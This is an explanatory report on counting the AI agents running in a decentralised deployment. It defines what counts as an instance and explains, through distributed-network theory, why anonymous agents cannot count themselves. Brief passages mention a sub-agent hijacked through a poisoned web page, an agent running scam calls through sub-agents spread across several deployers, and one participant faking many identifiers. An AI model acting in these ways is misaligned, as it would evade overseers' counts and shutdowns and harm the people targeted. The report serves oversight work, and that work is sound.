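# Counting the AI agents running in a decentralised deployment

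## What it means to count running AI agents

An AI agent is a software system that works towards a goal with little human supervision. A language model selects each step, such as running a command, opening a web page or sending a message, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model. A decentralised deployment is a set of agents on machines that no single party fully controls or observes. The machines may belong to several companies and private individuals, one person can start dozens of agents in an afternoon, and agents can start further agents. Counting them involves both ordinary record-keeping and an old problem in the theory of computer networks.

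The question "how many agents are running now?" has no answer until someone fixes the unit (what counts as one agent), the moment (how long "now" lasts, and whether a paused agent is running) and the boundary (whose machines and accounts are in scope). Depending on these choices, the ordinary coding-agent job worked through below counts as one, four or six agents.

Overseers have practical uses for a count of running agents. After an incident, investigators need to know how many agents took part before they can claim to have examined them all. A shutdown is complete only when no agent remains, and *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that stopping one agent may also mean stopping the agents it has created. A regulator who caps a deployment at, say, a thousand simultaneous agents needs some kind of count to enforce the cap. A cap can tolerate some error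 in the count, but investigations and shutdowns mostly can't, because even one missed agent may matter.

### The unit

Definitions of "AI agent" vary, so the OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* compares their most common features. Those definitions describe what an agent is, but a count also needs a rule for deciding whether something is one agent or several.

An agent instance is one running session of an AI model that works towards a goal with tools and memory. Copies of the same model that run separately are separate instances, even if they have identical instructions. That sets an instance apart from several things that people also call "the agent":

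- A model is a set of trained parameters, the weights. Any number of instances can use the same model.
- A copy of the weights is those parameters loaded onto particular chips. One loaded copy can serve many sessions at once, and Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) reports a benchmark of exactly this: how many simultaneous agents a hardware system can serve at acceptable speed.
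- A server process is a program that an operating system is executing. In Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, the company behind the Claude models describes a service in which Claude can start reasoning before any container for running code exists. The reverse also happens: in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a background shell command is a process with no agent attached.
- A user account identifies a customer, who may have one instance or hundreds.
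- A sub-agent is an instance that another instance started. It is a full instance in its own right, and the prefix only records its parentage.

Published definitions of an agent or an agent instance differ. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers for individual instances and defines an instance as a context window (the text available to the model) together with an initial user. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), written for the research institute Epoch AI, counts an agent as "one continuously running session" of a model. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, which documents a service that hosts agents for customers, uses "agent" for a saved configuration of model, instructions and tools, and "session" for a running instance of it. Microsoft uses "agent instance" for a specific deployment of a template, with a persistent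 identity in the customer's company directory. That instance can exist while nothing is running.

Suppose a programmer with one account starts a coding agent, which starts five sub-agents to work on parts of the job. Two of the five have paused. One machine, with one copy of one model's weights in a single server process, does the computing for all six agents.

| Unit | Count | Reason |
|---|---|---|
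| Model, copy of the weights, machine or server process | 1 | All six share it |
| User account | 1 | One programmer started the job |
| Deployment with a registered identity | 0 or 1 | It depends on whether the employer registered the coding agent |
| Saved configuration | 1 to 6 | Sub-agents may be copies of the coding agent or have saved configurations of their own |
| Session on a hosting service | 1 | The sub-agents work inside the coding agent's session |
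| Context window with an initial user | 6 | Each has its own conversation, paused or not |
| Continuously running session | 4 | The two paused sub-agents drop out |

The four in the last row depends on an interpretation, because Li and Bye do not mention sub-agents. It treats each sub-agent as its own session, which fits their purpose because each working sub-agent uses hardware. Even one company's terms can give two different counts. Anthropic's overview calls the whole session "a running agent instance", which gives a count of one, while its guide for developers who build on Claude Code calls sub-agents "separate agent instances", which gives a count of six.

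These definitions differ mostly because they serve different purposes. Li and Bye wanted to know how much work a stock of hardware can do, so paused sessions didn't matter to them. Chan and Kolt's group wanted a bank or an investigator to be able to look up the history of the particular instance they were dealing with, so they distinguished instances by causal independence. Under this definition, what one instance does has no effect on another unless the two interact or change something they share, such as a bank account. Asking a chatbot to regenerate a reply therefore creates a new instance, because the two versions of the conversation can now develop independently. If software merges two instances into a third that draws on both, there are three instances, because the original two can continue alongside it.

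For oversight, each separate context should count as one agent, because an attacker can hijack one sub-agent through a poisoned web page without affecting its four siblings, even though all of them run on the same weights. But defining an instance by its context window and user doesn't specify when it ends, so a conversation abandoned last spring would still count. Counting only running instances solves this, but it also excludes paused sub-agents, which keep their memory and can start again. The report for the programmer's job should therefore give the count as "four running, two paused", and an auditor who receives only "four" or "six" should ask whether the number includes paused agents.

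Pausing and resuming an agent should not increase the count. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest, in their paper on identifiers, that a reloaded instance keep its old identifier, and Claude Code likewise keeps a sub-agent's identifier when the sub-agent resumes. A user can still cause a double count by pasting an old conversation into a new session, because the records then show two unrelated instances for one line of work.

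### The moment and the boundary

The session statuses in an operator's records are an imperfect guide to which agents are running. Anthropic's *Session operations* lists four statuses for a hosted session: idle, running, rescheduling (a temporary error has occurred and the system is retrying) and terminated. A session that finishes its work becomes idle, not terminated, so an auditor who counts every session that isn't terminated will include completed jobs that nobody has archived. Counting only "running" sessions produces an undercount because it omits sessions that are retrying. It can also miss every agent in a workflow, a program that directs many agents in the background, because the session that started the workflow can be idle while the workflow is still open.

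The count also depends on the length of time it covers. Suppose a service starts 120 five-minute sessions an hour at a steady rate. The average number running at any instant is the starting rate times the duration, 120 × 1/12 = 10. The number that run at some time during a given hour is about 130, because ten are already under way at the start and 120 begin afterwards. Both figures are correct, although they differ by a factor of thirteen. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* sets a rule in advance, using only measurements from periods in which all the agents have been active for at least 30 seconds. That works on a test bench, where the tester decides how many agents to start. In a live deployment, such a rule would exclude short-lived agents, which may be the ones an investigator is looking for.

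A single instance can run partly in one organisation and partly in another. Anthropic's hosting service lets a customer keep the sandbox, the closed-off environment where the agent's commands run, on the customer's own infrastructure, while Anthropic runs the loop that calls the model. Audits of Anthropic and of the customer could both include that session, so adding the two totals would count it twice. Instances are likely to be missing from every total when people run agents on their own or rented hardware. Chan and Kolt's group use "decentralised" only for that arrangement, but this report also uses it for a deployment that several companies run together, each with good records of its own part.

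### Terms from network theory

Computer scientists studied counting in networks long before there were AI agents, and their terms work well for agents too. A node is one participant in a network and, here, the thing to be counted. A unique identifier is a label that belongs to only one node. In an anonymous network, all nodes run the same program and have no unique identifiers. Six copies of one model with the same instructions and no labels would come close to being an anonymous network.

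Commercial platforms usually label their agents. Anthropic's API lists the threads in a session, one for each agent, and gives every thread a unique identifier. The primary thread, which belongs to the agent that started the others, comes first. In network terms, that agent can serve as a leader, which is a node that the program marks as different from all the others. Much of the theory depends on whether a network has a leader.

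N is the true number of nodes. A size bound, N_max, is a number that the nodes know in advance to be at least N. Platform rules can supply one. According to Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, a hosted session can have at most 25 child threads at a time, including idle ones, so a session that delegates only through these threads has N_max = 26, counting the lead agent. The bound fails if the agent also starts a workflow, because workflow threads do not count towards the 25.

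Termination is the point at which the messages a node has received rule out every answer except the one it holds. Suppose a node has received messages from five others and its count is six. That count may well be correct, but if the messages so far would have been the same with a seventh node on a slow connection, the node can't yet declare its count final. It may hold the correct count indefinitely without ever reaching termination. An auditor who watches reports arrive from a deployment of unknown size has the same problem.

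Churn means that nodes join and leave during the count. With the five-minute sessions above, all the nodes running at the start of a ten-minute count will have been replaced by the end.

### Four kinds of answer

An exact count is a figure equal to N for a stated unit, moment and boundary. It needs a complete list, or an argument that nothing is missing from the list.

A statistical estimate is a figure with a stated error, such as "500, with a 95% interval from 430 to 570". If the sampling assumptions hold and one repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true number. If some agents never appear in any sample, the interval can be narrow and still miss the true number.

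A lower limit is a figure that N, the number of running instances, cannot be below. If the logs contain 40 distinct identifiers active at two o'clock, and no instance used two identifiers, then at least 40 instances were active at that time. This would disprove an operator's claim to have had 30, but the actual number could still be 41 or 4,000.

An upper limit is a number that N cannot exceed. It often comes from hardware, and Li and Bye apply similar reasoning to the world's supply of AI chips. A benchmark gives the number of agents that a machine can serve at a set speed, but an operator who accepts slower replies can run more, so a limit based on the benchmark may be too low. A paused agent needs almost no computing power, so a limit on computing power constrains the number of running agents much more than the number of paused ones.

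People confuse lower and upper limits most easily when the figure is zero. A search that finds no agents establishes only a lower limit of zero, meaning that at least zero agents are running, which is true of every deployment. Showing that a shutdown worked requires an upper limit of zero, which takes a different kind of evidence.

### Who is counting

What anyone can conclude also depends on what they have access to. The operator, the party that runs the agents, can see the most. Chan and Ezell's group note that a deployer, their word for an operator that serves agents to users, generally has access to all of an agent's outputs and in principle to its inputs, though it may choose not to store the inputs to protect users' privacy. They also wrote in 2024 that there were no methods for telling when an agent had created a sub-agent. That is now out of date for agents that stay within one product,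 since messages from a sub-agent in Anthropic's developer kit carry a reference to the call that created it. It still looks right for agents that act outside a single product. In one scenario from the paper on identifiers, an agent sets up a series of scam calls through sub-agents at several different deployers, and no single deployer's logs would include all of them. The paper also describes a user who combines the outputs of two hosted instances in a third system at home, which does not appear in the hosts' records.

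Outsiders include auditors, regulators, the owners of the websites and services that agents use, and the companies that rent out computing power. A service provider sees only the requests that reach its service. It can count access tokens, but a token usually belongs to a user or a device, so ten agents may share one, and the same agent will use a different token elsewhere. An auditor can ask the operator for records but must judge whether they are complete. In his blog summary of the paper *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan says that all of this becomes much harder once users run agents themselves, because no deployer has access to the inputs and outputs. He suggests that cloud companies could look for unusually heavy use, and that a bank could demand a digital signature that identifies the agent. Either measure would give a partial count at best, because the cloud company would miss light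 users and the bank would learn only about agents that try to use it.

The remaining observers are the agents themselves, which increasingly work in groups and exchange messages. How well they can count each other depends on what the software gives them. In Claude Code, a sub-agent that has a tool for sending messages starts with a list of the other named agents in its session. A sub-agent made by copying its parent's conversation doesn't get this list and has to rely on whatever that conversation contained. An agent with neither a list nor a name has only its own program and the messages it receives.

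## Why identical nodes cannot count themselves

Identical agents cannot work out how many of them there are from their program and messages alone. The proof comes from network theory, with nodes in place of agents. *Distributed anonymous discrete function computation and averaging* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis, 2011) examines what a network of identical, anonymous nodes can compute, and shows that it cannot compute the number of nodes.

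### The frequency theorem

In their model, the nodes sit in a fixed, connected network whose links carry messages both ways. Time runs in rounds. In each round, every node sends messages to its neighbours, reads what they sent, and updates its memory and its current answer. Every message arrives, and arrives on time. The restrictions are on the nodes:

- They are identical. Any two nodes with the same number of neighbours run the same program.
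- They are anonymous. A node can tell its own neighbours apart, but it has no name that the rest of the network would recognise.
- They are deterministic. The same memory and the same messages always lead to the same next step, so nodes can't flip coins.
- Their memory is limited and does not grow with the network.
- They have no size bound N_max and no other information about the network as a whole.

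Each node also has a starting value from a fixed list, such as 0 or 1. The nodes succeed if all of them eventually hold the right answer and keep it, on every connected network and for every choice of starting values. They don't have to detect that they have finished. This standard is lenient, so proving that nodes can't meet it is a strong result.

By Theorem 3.1 of the paper, any function the nodes can compute depends only on the frequencies of their starting values, meaning the fraction p_k of the N nodes that start with each value k. If every node starts with 0, then p_0 = 1 whether there are three nodes or three million, so the nodes must give the same answer in both cases and therefore can't compute N. The theorem holds even if each node has unlimited memory.

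The nodes can answer many useful questions that depend only on frequencies, such as which of two values is in the majority. With unlimited memory, they can also compute the exact share of nodes that hold each value. But they can't determine whether the number of 1s is odd, whether the 1s outnumber the 0s by at least ten, or whether exactly one node holds a given value. A thousand identical agents could work out that a tenth of them are idle, but not that there are a hundred idle agents.

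### A ring of three and a ring of six

Suppose three nodes form one ring and six form another, and all nine run the same program and start with the value 0. In the first round, they all send the same message to the left and the same message to the right, so they all receive the same pair of messages and update their memories in the same way. They therefore begin the second round identical, and they stay identical after every later round. If the nodes in the small ring ever settle on the answer 3, the six nodes in the large ring will wrongly settle on 3 as well.

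Different starting values don't help if the pattern repeats. *Distributed anonymous function computation in information fusion and multiagent systems*, an earlier conference paper by the same authors, shows a ring of three nodes with the values 1, 2 and 3 next to a ring of six with the values 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. Each node in the small ring has two counterparts in the large one, and the neighbours of each counterpart are themselves counterparts of its neighbours, so the messages match in every round, as before. A node labelled 1 therefore can't tell whether there is another 1 on the far side of the ring. Labels make counting possible only if each label is guaranteed to belong to one node.

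To complete the theorem, Hendrickx and colleagues show, using a network in which every node is linked to every other, that exchanging two nodes' starting values can't change the answer. Suppose four nodes start with the values 1, 1, 0, 0 and six nodes start with 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, so that half of each group starts with 1. Repeating the first pattern three times and the second twice produces two rings of twelve, each with six 1s. By the ring argument, this repetition doesn't change the answer. The two rings differ only in the order of their values, which doesn't change it either. So the four nodes and the six nodes must give the same answer, and the same reasoning works for any two sets of starting values with equal frequencies.

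It does not help to tell the nodes that N_max = 10. Both three and six are below ten, and the extra fact is the same in both rings, so it changes nothing about how the messages match. When all starting values are equal, the argument in fact covers rings of any two sizes, because every node in every such ring goes through the same sequence of states. A bound would settle the matter only if it left a single possible size. (Once nodes have identifiers, a bound does a good deal more, as the aggregate-and-broadcast algorithm shows.)

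### Counting from a leader

A single leader is enough to let nodes distinguish a ring from a larger one that repeats its pattern. If a ring of three has one leader, the ring of six that repeats it has two, so nodes that know there is only one leader can rule out the larger ring.

*Polynomial Anonymous Dynamic Distributed Computing without a Unique Leader* (Kowalski and Mosteiro, 2021) describes one way to count N nodes using leaders. Every node knows the number of leaders, ℓ, and every ordinary node starts with ℓ units. The nodes repeatedly average their holdings with their neighbours, and the leaders regularly remove from circulation whatever has reached them. The ordinary nodes start with ℓ × (N − ℓ) units in total, so each leader eventually collects about N − ℓ. With six nodes, two of them leaders, there are eight units and each leader collects about four. Adding the two leaders gives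 six. The real algorithm has to test a series of guesses at N, because the right amount of averaging depends on N. The number of rounds it needs grows slightly faster than N to the fourth power.

Di Luna and Viglietta (2022), in *Computing in Anonymous Dynamic Networks Is Linear*, found a much faster method for networks with one leader. It works even if the links change in every round, as long as the network is connected in each one. Their nodes group each other into classes by history, so that two nodes are in the same class if they started alike and have received the same messages since. Suppose that in one round each node in class A receives a messages from class B, and each node in class B receives b messages from class A. Both figures describe the same links, so, provided that neither class splits in that round,

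(size of A) × a = (size of B) × b.

The leader is the only member of its class, and this determines the sizes of the other classes. In a ring of six with one leader, the leader's two neighbours soon form a class, the next two nodes form another, and the node opposite the leader forms a class alone. The leader receives two messages a round from its neighbours' class, and each neighbour receives one from the leader, so that class has 1 × 2 = 2 members. Each of those two exchanges one message with a node in the next class, which therefore also has two members. The opposite node receives two messages from that class, and each member of that class receives one from the opposite node, so the opposite node's class has 2 × 1 / 2 = 1 member. The total is 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6.

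This count depends on knowing how many leaders there are. If a second leader sits opposite the first in the ring of six and nobody has noticed, the same arithmetic gives 3 instead of 6. Software agents could make a similar error if someone duplicated the lead agent's session and each copy carried on as if it were the only lead.

Kowalski and Mosteiro proved that having leaders doesn't help deterministic nodes count themselves, whatever method they use, if the number of leaders is unknown. In the simplest version of their construction, a network of five has one leader linked to four ordinary nodes, which are also linked to each other in pairs. A network of ten has two leaders and eight ordinary nodes, arranged so that every leader again has four ordinary neighbours and every ordinary node has one leader and one ordinary node as neighbours. By the same round-by-round argument as before, the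 nodes can't tell the two networks apart. Even an approximate count fails, because any single answer is wrong by a factor of at least √2, about 1.41, for one of the two sizes. Larger versions of the construction can make this factor arbitrarily large.

### The right number and the final number

Hendrickx and colleagues show the difference between holding the right answer and terminating with a detection problem that is much easier than counting. Every node starts with 0 or 1, and the task is to determine whether any node started with 1. A node outputs 1 if it started with 1 or has received a 1 from a neighbour, and it passes the 1 on. Otherwise it outputs 0. A 1 travels one link per round, so in a network of N nodes every node has the right answer within N rounds.

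A node's answer of 1 is final because nothing can undo it, but a node can't confirm an answer of 0 while N is unknown, since a 1 may still be on its way from further off. So if the question is whether any agent is still running, "yes" can be conclusive at once, but "no" stays provisional until there is a limit on how far away an unheard agent could be. An upper bound N_max on the network's size would set that limit, and receiving no 1 after N_max rounds would confirm that a node's 0 was right.

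Counting from a leader has the same two stages. Di Luna and Viglietta say that a network has stabilised when no node will change its answer again, whether or not the nodes know it. Their one-leader method stabilises on the right count within 2N − 2 rounds and terminates within 3N − 2. Most of the difference is waiting time, and the reason for the wait is simple. Suppose a node has accounted for six nodes and suspects a seventh. The network is connected in every round, so in every round news from outside the six reaches at least one more of them. After six rounds it must have reached them all. If nothing unexpected turns up in that time, there is no seventh node. (The complete algorithm has further checks, because a node's picture of the most recent rounds is always incomplete and its class sizes may be wrong at first.)

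*Optimal Computation in Anonymous Dynamic Networks*, a later paper by the same two authors, extends the method to several leaders and reports the figures for networks with unique identifiers. The table gives the maximum number of rounds each method needs, assuming deterministic nodes and a network that is connected in every round.

| What the nodes have | Rounds to hold N | Rounds to know it is final | Both figures for N = 1,000 |
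|---|---|---|---|
| No leader, or an unknown number of leaders | Impossible | Impossible | None |
| One leader | 2N − 2 | 3N − 2 | 1,998 and 2,998 |
| Two leaders, number known | 2N − 2 | 7N − 6 | 1,998 and 6,994 |
| Five leaders, number known | 2N − 2 | 31N − 30 | 1,998 and 30,970 |
| Unique identifiers | N | N + 1 | 1,000 and 1,001 |

The general formula for termination with ℓ leaders is (ℓ² + ℓ + 1)(N − 1) + 1 rounds, so extra leaders make this method slower, at least in the worst case. With one leader, Di Luna and Viglietta prove that every method needs nearly 2N rounds just to settle on the right count. Anonymity therefore adds rounds even when counting is possible, but only a modest number. The messages are a bigger problem, since each node has to pass on its whole history.

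If the network can split apart temporarily, a terminating count also requires the nodes to know a limit on how long, for example that the links seen over any ten rounds always connect everyone. Di Luna and Viglietta show that without such a limit, the nodes can't terminate with the right answer to any question that depends on other nodes' values. Whatever program a node runs, it can remain cut off until it stops waiting, and it then answers as if it were alone. A lead agent that has received nothing new for an hour can safely end its count only if every running agent would certainly have made contact within that hour.

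This matters because many networks offer no such guarantee. Berenbrink, Elsässer and colleagues (2026), in *Counting in Population Protocols on Graphs*, study one kind using population protocols, in which nodes interact in pairs. A random scheduler picks one link at a time, with every link equally likely, and randomly makes one of its two nodes the initiator and the other the responder. The nodes have no identifiers and no information about the network. They don't need random number generators, because they can extract random bits from these roles. The model therefore assumes a good deal of very regular randomness, whereas messages between real agents are unlikely to be so evenly spread.

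The assignment of roles already breaks some of the symmetry. If every node starts with one token, and one node hands all its tokens to the other whenever two nodes with tokens interact, a single node eventually holds all N tokens without anyone appointing a leader. This is slow on many networks, and the faster protocol in the paper does need a leader. The nodes first make a rough estimate of N, and the leader then introduces a large number of tokens, on the order of N squared. Neighbours even out their holdings until each node has about the same amount, and every node divides the total by its own share. With ten nodes and 1,000 tokens, each node ends up with between 98 and 102, and 1,000 divided by any of these numbers rounds to 10. The nodes stabilise on the exact count with high probability, meaning the chance of failure shrinks towards zero as the network grows.

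They still can't tell when they have finished counting, and Berenbrink and colleagues prove that no protocol of this type could do so reliably. Suppose a protocol can terminate correctly on some small network, and that network is then attached to a much larger one by a single link. The scheduler may leave the link unused until the small group has finished, in which case the group declares its own size to be the final count. The probability of this does not shrink as the larger network grows, even with a leader. The problem is worse without a leader, because a large network can contain many such groups, and the probability that none of them stops too early falls exponentially with the size of the network.

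### Coin flips in a ring of unknown size

Hendrickx and colleagues ruled out random choices because they were studying anonymous nodes, and nodes that can choose at random can give themselves names. But the software around a language model usually picks the model's words partly at random, so six copies of one model with the same instructions will soon behave differently, and the simple form of the ring argument doesn't apply to them.

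In *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, Itai and Rodeh gave every node in a ring its own random number generator. If the nodes know how many of them there are, N, they can then choose a leader. Each node becomes a candidate with probability 1/N, and each candidate sends a marker round the ring so that every node can count the candidates. If there is exactly one, it wins. If there are several, they repeat the procedure among themselves with the probability adjusted, and if there are none, every node that was still in the running tries again. In a large ring this takes about 2.44 rounds on average, each lasting one trip round the ring.

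If the nodes don't know N, coin flips help much less. Itai and Rodeh state that every algorithm for finding the ring's size has some chance of a wrong result for some values of N, and that without further information no algorithm that terminates can keep that chance below a fixed limit. Kowalski and Mosteiro prove a similar result for networks with no leader or an unknown number of leaders. Their argument applies, for example, to an algorithm that stops after ten rounds on a ring of three and correctly answers 3, with each node flipping one coin per round. Some particular set of thirty coin flips leads to that result. If the same algorithm runs on an enormous ring, those flips will by chance repeat along a stretch so long that no message from beyond it can reach the middle within ten rounds. The nodes in the middle then go through exactly what the three nodes went through, so they stop and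 answer 3.

Such coincidences are extremely rare. The thirty flips alone match with a probability of one in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion, and the neighbours on both sides have to match as well. The proof relies on arbitrarily long rings, so it has little bearing on networks of a realistic size. If the nodes know any upper bound on N, an algorithm in the paper *Calling Names on Nameless Networks* terminates with an error probability that the designer can choose. If they also know a lower bound within a factor of two of the upper one, another algorithm always succeeds. Itai and Rodeh have a similar condition for rings, that N is at least some known number and less than twice that number. The factor of two matters because a range that narrow never contains both a ring's size and its double. The bound N_max = 10 on its own allows both three and six, whereas "between six and ten" allows no such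 pair.

Nodes in a ring with no known bound on its size can still compute that size with high probability if they don't need to detect when they have finished. Itai and Rodeh describe an algorithm that does this. All messages eventually stop, but no node can detect that the computation is over. An outsider could do so by inspecting every link, but nobody can inspect every link in a decentralised deployment, so an overseer can't tell when the count is finished either.

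### Random identifiers

The practical solution is for each node to draw a long random number and use it as a name. To count the nodes in a ring, each node sends its number to the right, the other nodes pass it on, and the sender counts the steps until it comes back. A node in the ring of three counts three steps, and a node in the ring of six normally counts six. But if the node halfway round the ring of six has drawn the same number, each of the two mistakes the other's number for its own and answers 3. This is the same error as in the earlier ring argument, but it now occurs only if nodes draw the same number by chance.

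If N nodes each draw a random 128-bit number, there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs of nodes, and any given pair matches with probability 1/2¹²⁸. For a billion nodes, there are about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible numbers, so the probability that at least two nodes share a number is about 1.5 in 10²¹. With 64-bit numbers the probability would be nearly 3%, and with 32-bit numbers a match would be practically certain.

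Di Luna and Viglietta object that a network has to know roughly how large it is before it can choose a suitable length for its random names. They are right in principle, but 128 bits are enough for any deployment possible on present hardware. A match doesn't become more likely than not until there are about 2 × 10¹⁹ nodes. They also consider random names unsuitable for safety-critical systems, where any chance of failure is unacceptable. This seems too strict for counting agents when the chance of a match is 1.5 in 10²¹, because ordinary mistakes are far more likely to spoil the result. For instance, two sessions restored from one saved copy may carry the same identifier. Several copies of a model may well choose the same name if each writes a "random" one itself instead of calling a proper random number generator.

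Honest software agents can easily avoid the theorem's limit. Their operator can tell them to draw random identifiers, a hosting platform can assign identifiers, or the agent that started the others can serve as the single leader. The theorem still rules out counting without randomness when the agents rely only on their shared program and on messages that carry no names, and more computing power or cleverer analysis wouldn't change that.

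A fixed random identifier lets others track whoever carries it, a concern Di Luna and Viglietta mention about the contact-tracing apps of the COVID-19 pandemic. If an operator removes identifiers for this reason without replacing them, the agents may still be able to report what share of them are idle or faulty, but not how many there are. Counting by identifier also depends on honest agents, because one participant can generate a hundred identifiers and pass for a hundred agents.

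## The aggregate-and-broadcast algorithm

Nodes with unique identifiers can count themselves exactly. In the simplest method, every node sends its identifier to its neighbours, passes on each new identifier it receives, and counts the different identifiers it has collected. Saha, Marshall and Reina call this the All-2-All method in *Memory and communication efficient algorithm for decentralized counting of nodes in networks* (2021). If a transmission to all of a node's neighbours counts as one message, each of the N nodes sends N messages, one for each identifier, so the network sends N² in total. Each node also has to store N identifiers.

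Saha, Marshall and Reina (2019) propose an alternative, the aggregate-and-broadcast algorithm, for systems such as robot swarms and sensor networks, where memory and radio time are scarce. The nodes first add up their counts locally, and some of them then broadcast subtotals to the whole network. The algorithm assumes a fixed, connected network with two-way links, in which every node has a unique identifier, is given a size bound N_max, and moves between steps in sync with the others. Their preprint, *A memory and communication efficient algorithm for decentralized counting of nodes*, gives the full pseudocode and proofs.

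### Four states

The algorithm is based on a method for counting the nodes of a tree. Each outermost node passes its count to its parent and drops out, and this repeats until the root holds the total. A general network has no root or parents, so nodes decide where to pass their counts by comparing how many neighbours they have.

Every node starts in the active state with a count of 1, for itself. In two preliminary exchanges, the nodes find out who their neighbours are and how many neighbours each of those has. After that, each active node keeps track of its effective degree, which is the number of its neighbours that are still active, and of the effective degrees of those neighbours. What a node does in each step depends on its state:

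- An active node adds any counts it receives to its own and stops listing the senders as active. If it received no counts in this step, and none of its active neighbours has a lower effective degree than it does, it announces that it is becoming a leaf.
- A leaf checks which neighbours are still active, leaving out any that became leaves at the same moment. If there are some, it divides its count equally among them and becomes inactive. If there are none, it becomes a residue.
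- A residue broadcasts its identifier and its count, then becomes inactive.
- An inactive node has nothing left to hand over.

Nodes in all four states forward the residues' broadcasts. A node adds a residue's count to its total the first time it receives that residue's broadcast, and ignores repeats.

The final total is N because no step creates or destroys any part of the count. Saha and colleagues prove that the counts of the active nodes and the residues still add up to N after each round of handing over. Such an invariant is usually called conservation of mass, a term that *Investigating the Cost of Anonymity on Dynamic Networks* (2015) mentions in connection with a related family of protocols.

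### A line of five nodes

Suppose five nodes form a line, numbered 1 to 5. The end nodes have one neighbour each and the others have two. Nodes 1 and 5 can become leaves at once. So can node 3, because its neighbours also have an effective degree of 2 and a tie is sufficient. Nodes 2 and 4 have to wait, since each is next to an end node with a lower degree. The pseudocode then runs as follows.

| Step | What happens |
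|---|---|
| 0 | Nodes 1, 3 and 5 announce that they are becoming leaves |
| 1 | Node 1 sends 1 to node 2, node 5 sends 1 to node 4, and node 3 sends ½ to each of them; all three senders become inactive |
| 2 | Nodes 2 and 4 each reach a count of 1 + 1 + ½ = 2.5 and have no active neighbours left |
| 3 | Nodes 2 and 4 announce that they are becoming leaves |
| 4 | Neither has anyone to hand its count to, so both become residues |
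| 5 | Each broadcasts its 2.5 |
| 6 | Node 3 has received both broadcasts and has a total of 5 |
| 7 | Nodes 2 and 4 have a total of 5 |
| 8 | Nodes 1 and 5 have a total of 5 |

Every node now has the right answer, but none of them can stop yet, because a node can have an incomplete total without any sign that counts are missing. In a longer line of nine nodes, for example, nodes 4, 5 and 6 become residues almost immediately with a count of 1 each, and nodes 2 and 8 become residues a little later with a count of 3 each. Node 1's total stays at 6 from step 7 to step 11, then rises to 9 in step 12, when the broadcast from node 8 arrives.

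The stopping time therefore comes from a worst-case calculation. Each round of handing over takes at most three steps and removes at least one active node, so no active nodes remain after 3N steps. The last residues broadcast within two more steps, and a broadcast takes at most N − 1 steps to reach the furthest node. The total is 3N + 2 + N − 1 = 4N + 1. Since N is unknown to the nodes, they run for 4N_max + 1 steps. The line of five runs for 21 steps with N_max = 5 and for 401 steps with N_max = 100.

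If N_max is too low, the nodes can stop early and disagree on the total. On a line of 1,000 nodes with N_max set to 100, the end nodes would stop with a total of 399 and a node in the middle with 797. The mistake is obvious here because both totals exceed N_max.

An unfinished total is still a lower limit on N. Saha and colleagues point out that neither a node's own count nor its running total can exceed N. If a regulator has capped a deployment at 1,000 agents and the total at any honest node passes 1,000, the regulator can conclude that the cap is broken without waiting for the stopping time.

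### Messages, memory and speed

Saha and colleagues give the number of messages as N(4 + r + d) − r for a network of N nodes with r residues and an average of d neighbours per node. Every node sends its identity, its number of neighbours and its leaf announcement, and every node except the residues sends a count, which makes 4N − r messages. Updates about effective degrees add Nd. Every node also sends or forwards each residue's broadcast once, which adds Nr.

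For the line of five, r is 2 and d is 1.6, so the formula gives 5 × 7.6 − 2 = 36 messages, against 25 for All-2-All. The true figure is 32. Although the paper presents its message counts as exact, Nd is a loose upper limit, because each link causes at most one update and a network has only Nd/2 links. By either count, the algorithm sends more messages than All-2-All on a network this small.

The algorithm does much better on a large network with few residues. With N = 1,000, d = 20 and an assumed r = 50, the formula gives 1,000 × 74 − 50 = 73,950 messages, compared with 1,000,000 for All-2-All. A typical node stores about 2d + r + 5 = 95 numbers instead of 1,000 identifiers.

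The saving depends on r, which can be large. In a ring, every node has two neighbours, so all the nodes become leaves at the same time, find no active neighbours and turn into residues with a count of 1 each. The broadcast phase is then the same as All-2-All, and the earlier messages are wasted. The same happens in a complete network, where every node is linked to every other, such as a group of AI agents that can all message one another. A long line is only slightly better. In a line of 1,000 nodes, 996 become residues, and the algorithm sends 999,008 messages.

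Saha and colleagues simulated the algorithm on four types of random network, with 1,000 networks for each size and type:

- In scale-free networks, new nodes tend to attach themselves to nodes that already have many links, which produces a few very well-connected hubs.
- In purely random networks, every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link.
- In small-world networks, nodes start with links to their nearest neighbours, and half of these links then move to random nodes.
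- In random geometric networks, nodes lie scattered over an area and have links to all others within a fixed distance, like radios with limited range.

In networks of 10,000 nodes, fewer than 2% of nodes became residues in the first three types, and about 7% did in the geometric networks. The algorithm therefore needed far fewer messages than All-2-All on all four types.

The aggregate-and-broadcast algorithm is slower than All-2-All on large scale-free, random and small-world networks. All-2-All gives every node the right count after D steps, where D is the network's diameter, the number of links between the two nodes furthest apart. Saha and colleagues report that aggregate-and-broadcast is faster on large geometric networks, but this is doubtful. They drew curves showing how the diameter grows with N, rather than simulating All-2-All, and scaled the curves to make the comparison easier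 to read. Any residue's broadcast also takes at least D/2 steps to reach the node furthest from it, so aggregate-and-broadcast must be less than twice as fast as All-2-All. On a geometric network, residues are likely to be scattered all over the area, so some will be near the edge and the possible gain is smaller still.

These times measure how long the nodes take to reach the right count. The new algorithm compares much worse if the nodes must also detect that the count is final. Given the same N_max, All-2-All can stop after N_max − 1 steps, about a quarter of the new algorithm's 4N_max + 1, because by then every identifier has reached every node.

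### Whether the nodes need a size bound

Saha and colleagues say their nodes need the size bound N_max because of a theorem by Hendrickx and colleagues, which they read as ruling out an exact count by any algorithm of finite complexity. But that theorem is about anonymous nodes with limited memory, and the nodes in Saha and colleagues' algorithm have unique identifiers and memory that grows with the network. Even if the theorem did apply, N_max would not help, because identical nodes can't count themselves even when they know a bound on the network's size.

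The aggregate-and-broadcast algorithm needs the bound for a different reason. When node 1 passes its count to node 2, the algorithm keeps no record that the count came from node 1. The residues broadcast sums, and a node that receives one can't tell from it whether more are coming. A method that keeps the identifiers can work without a bound.

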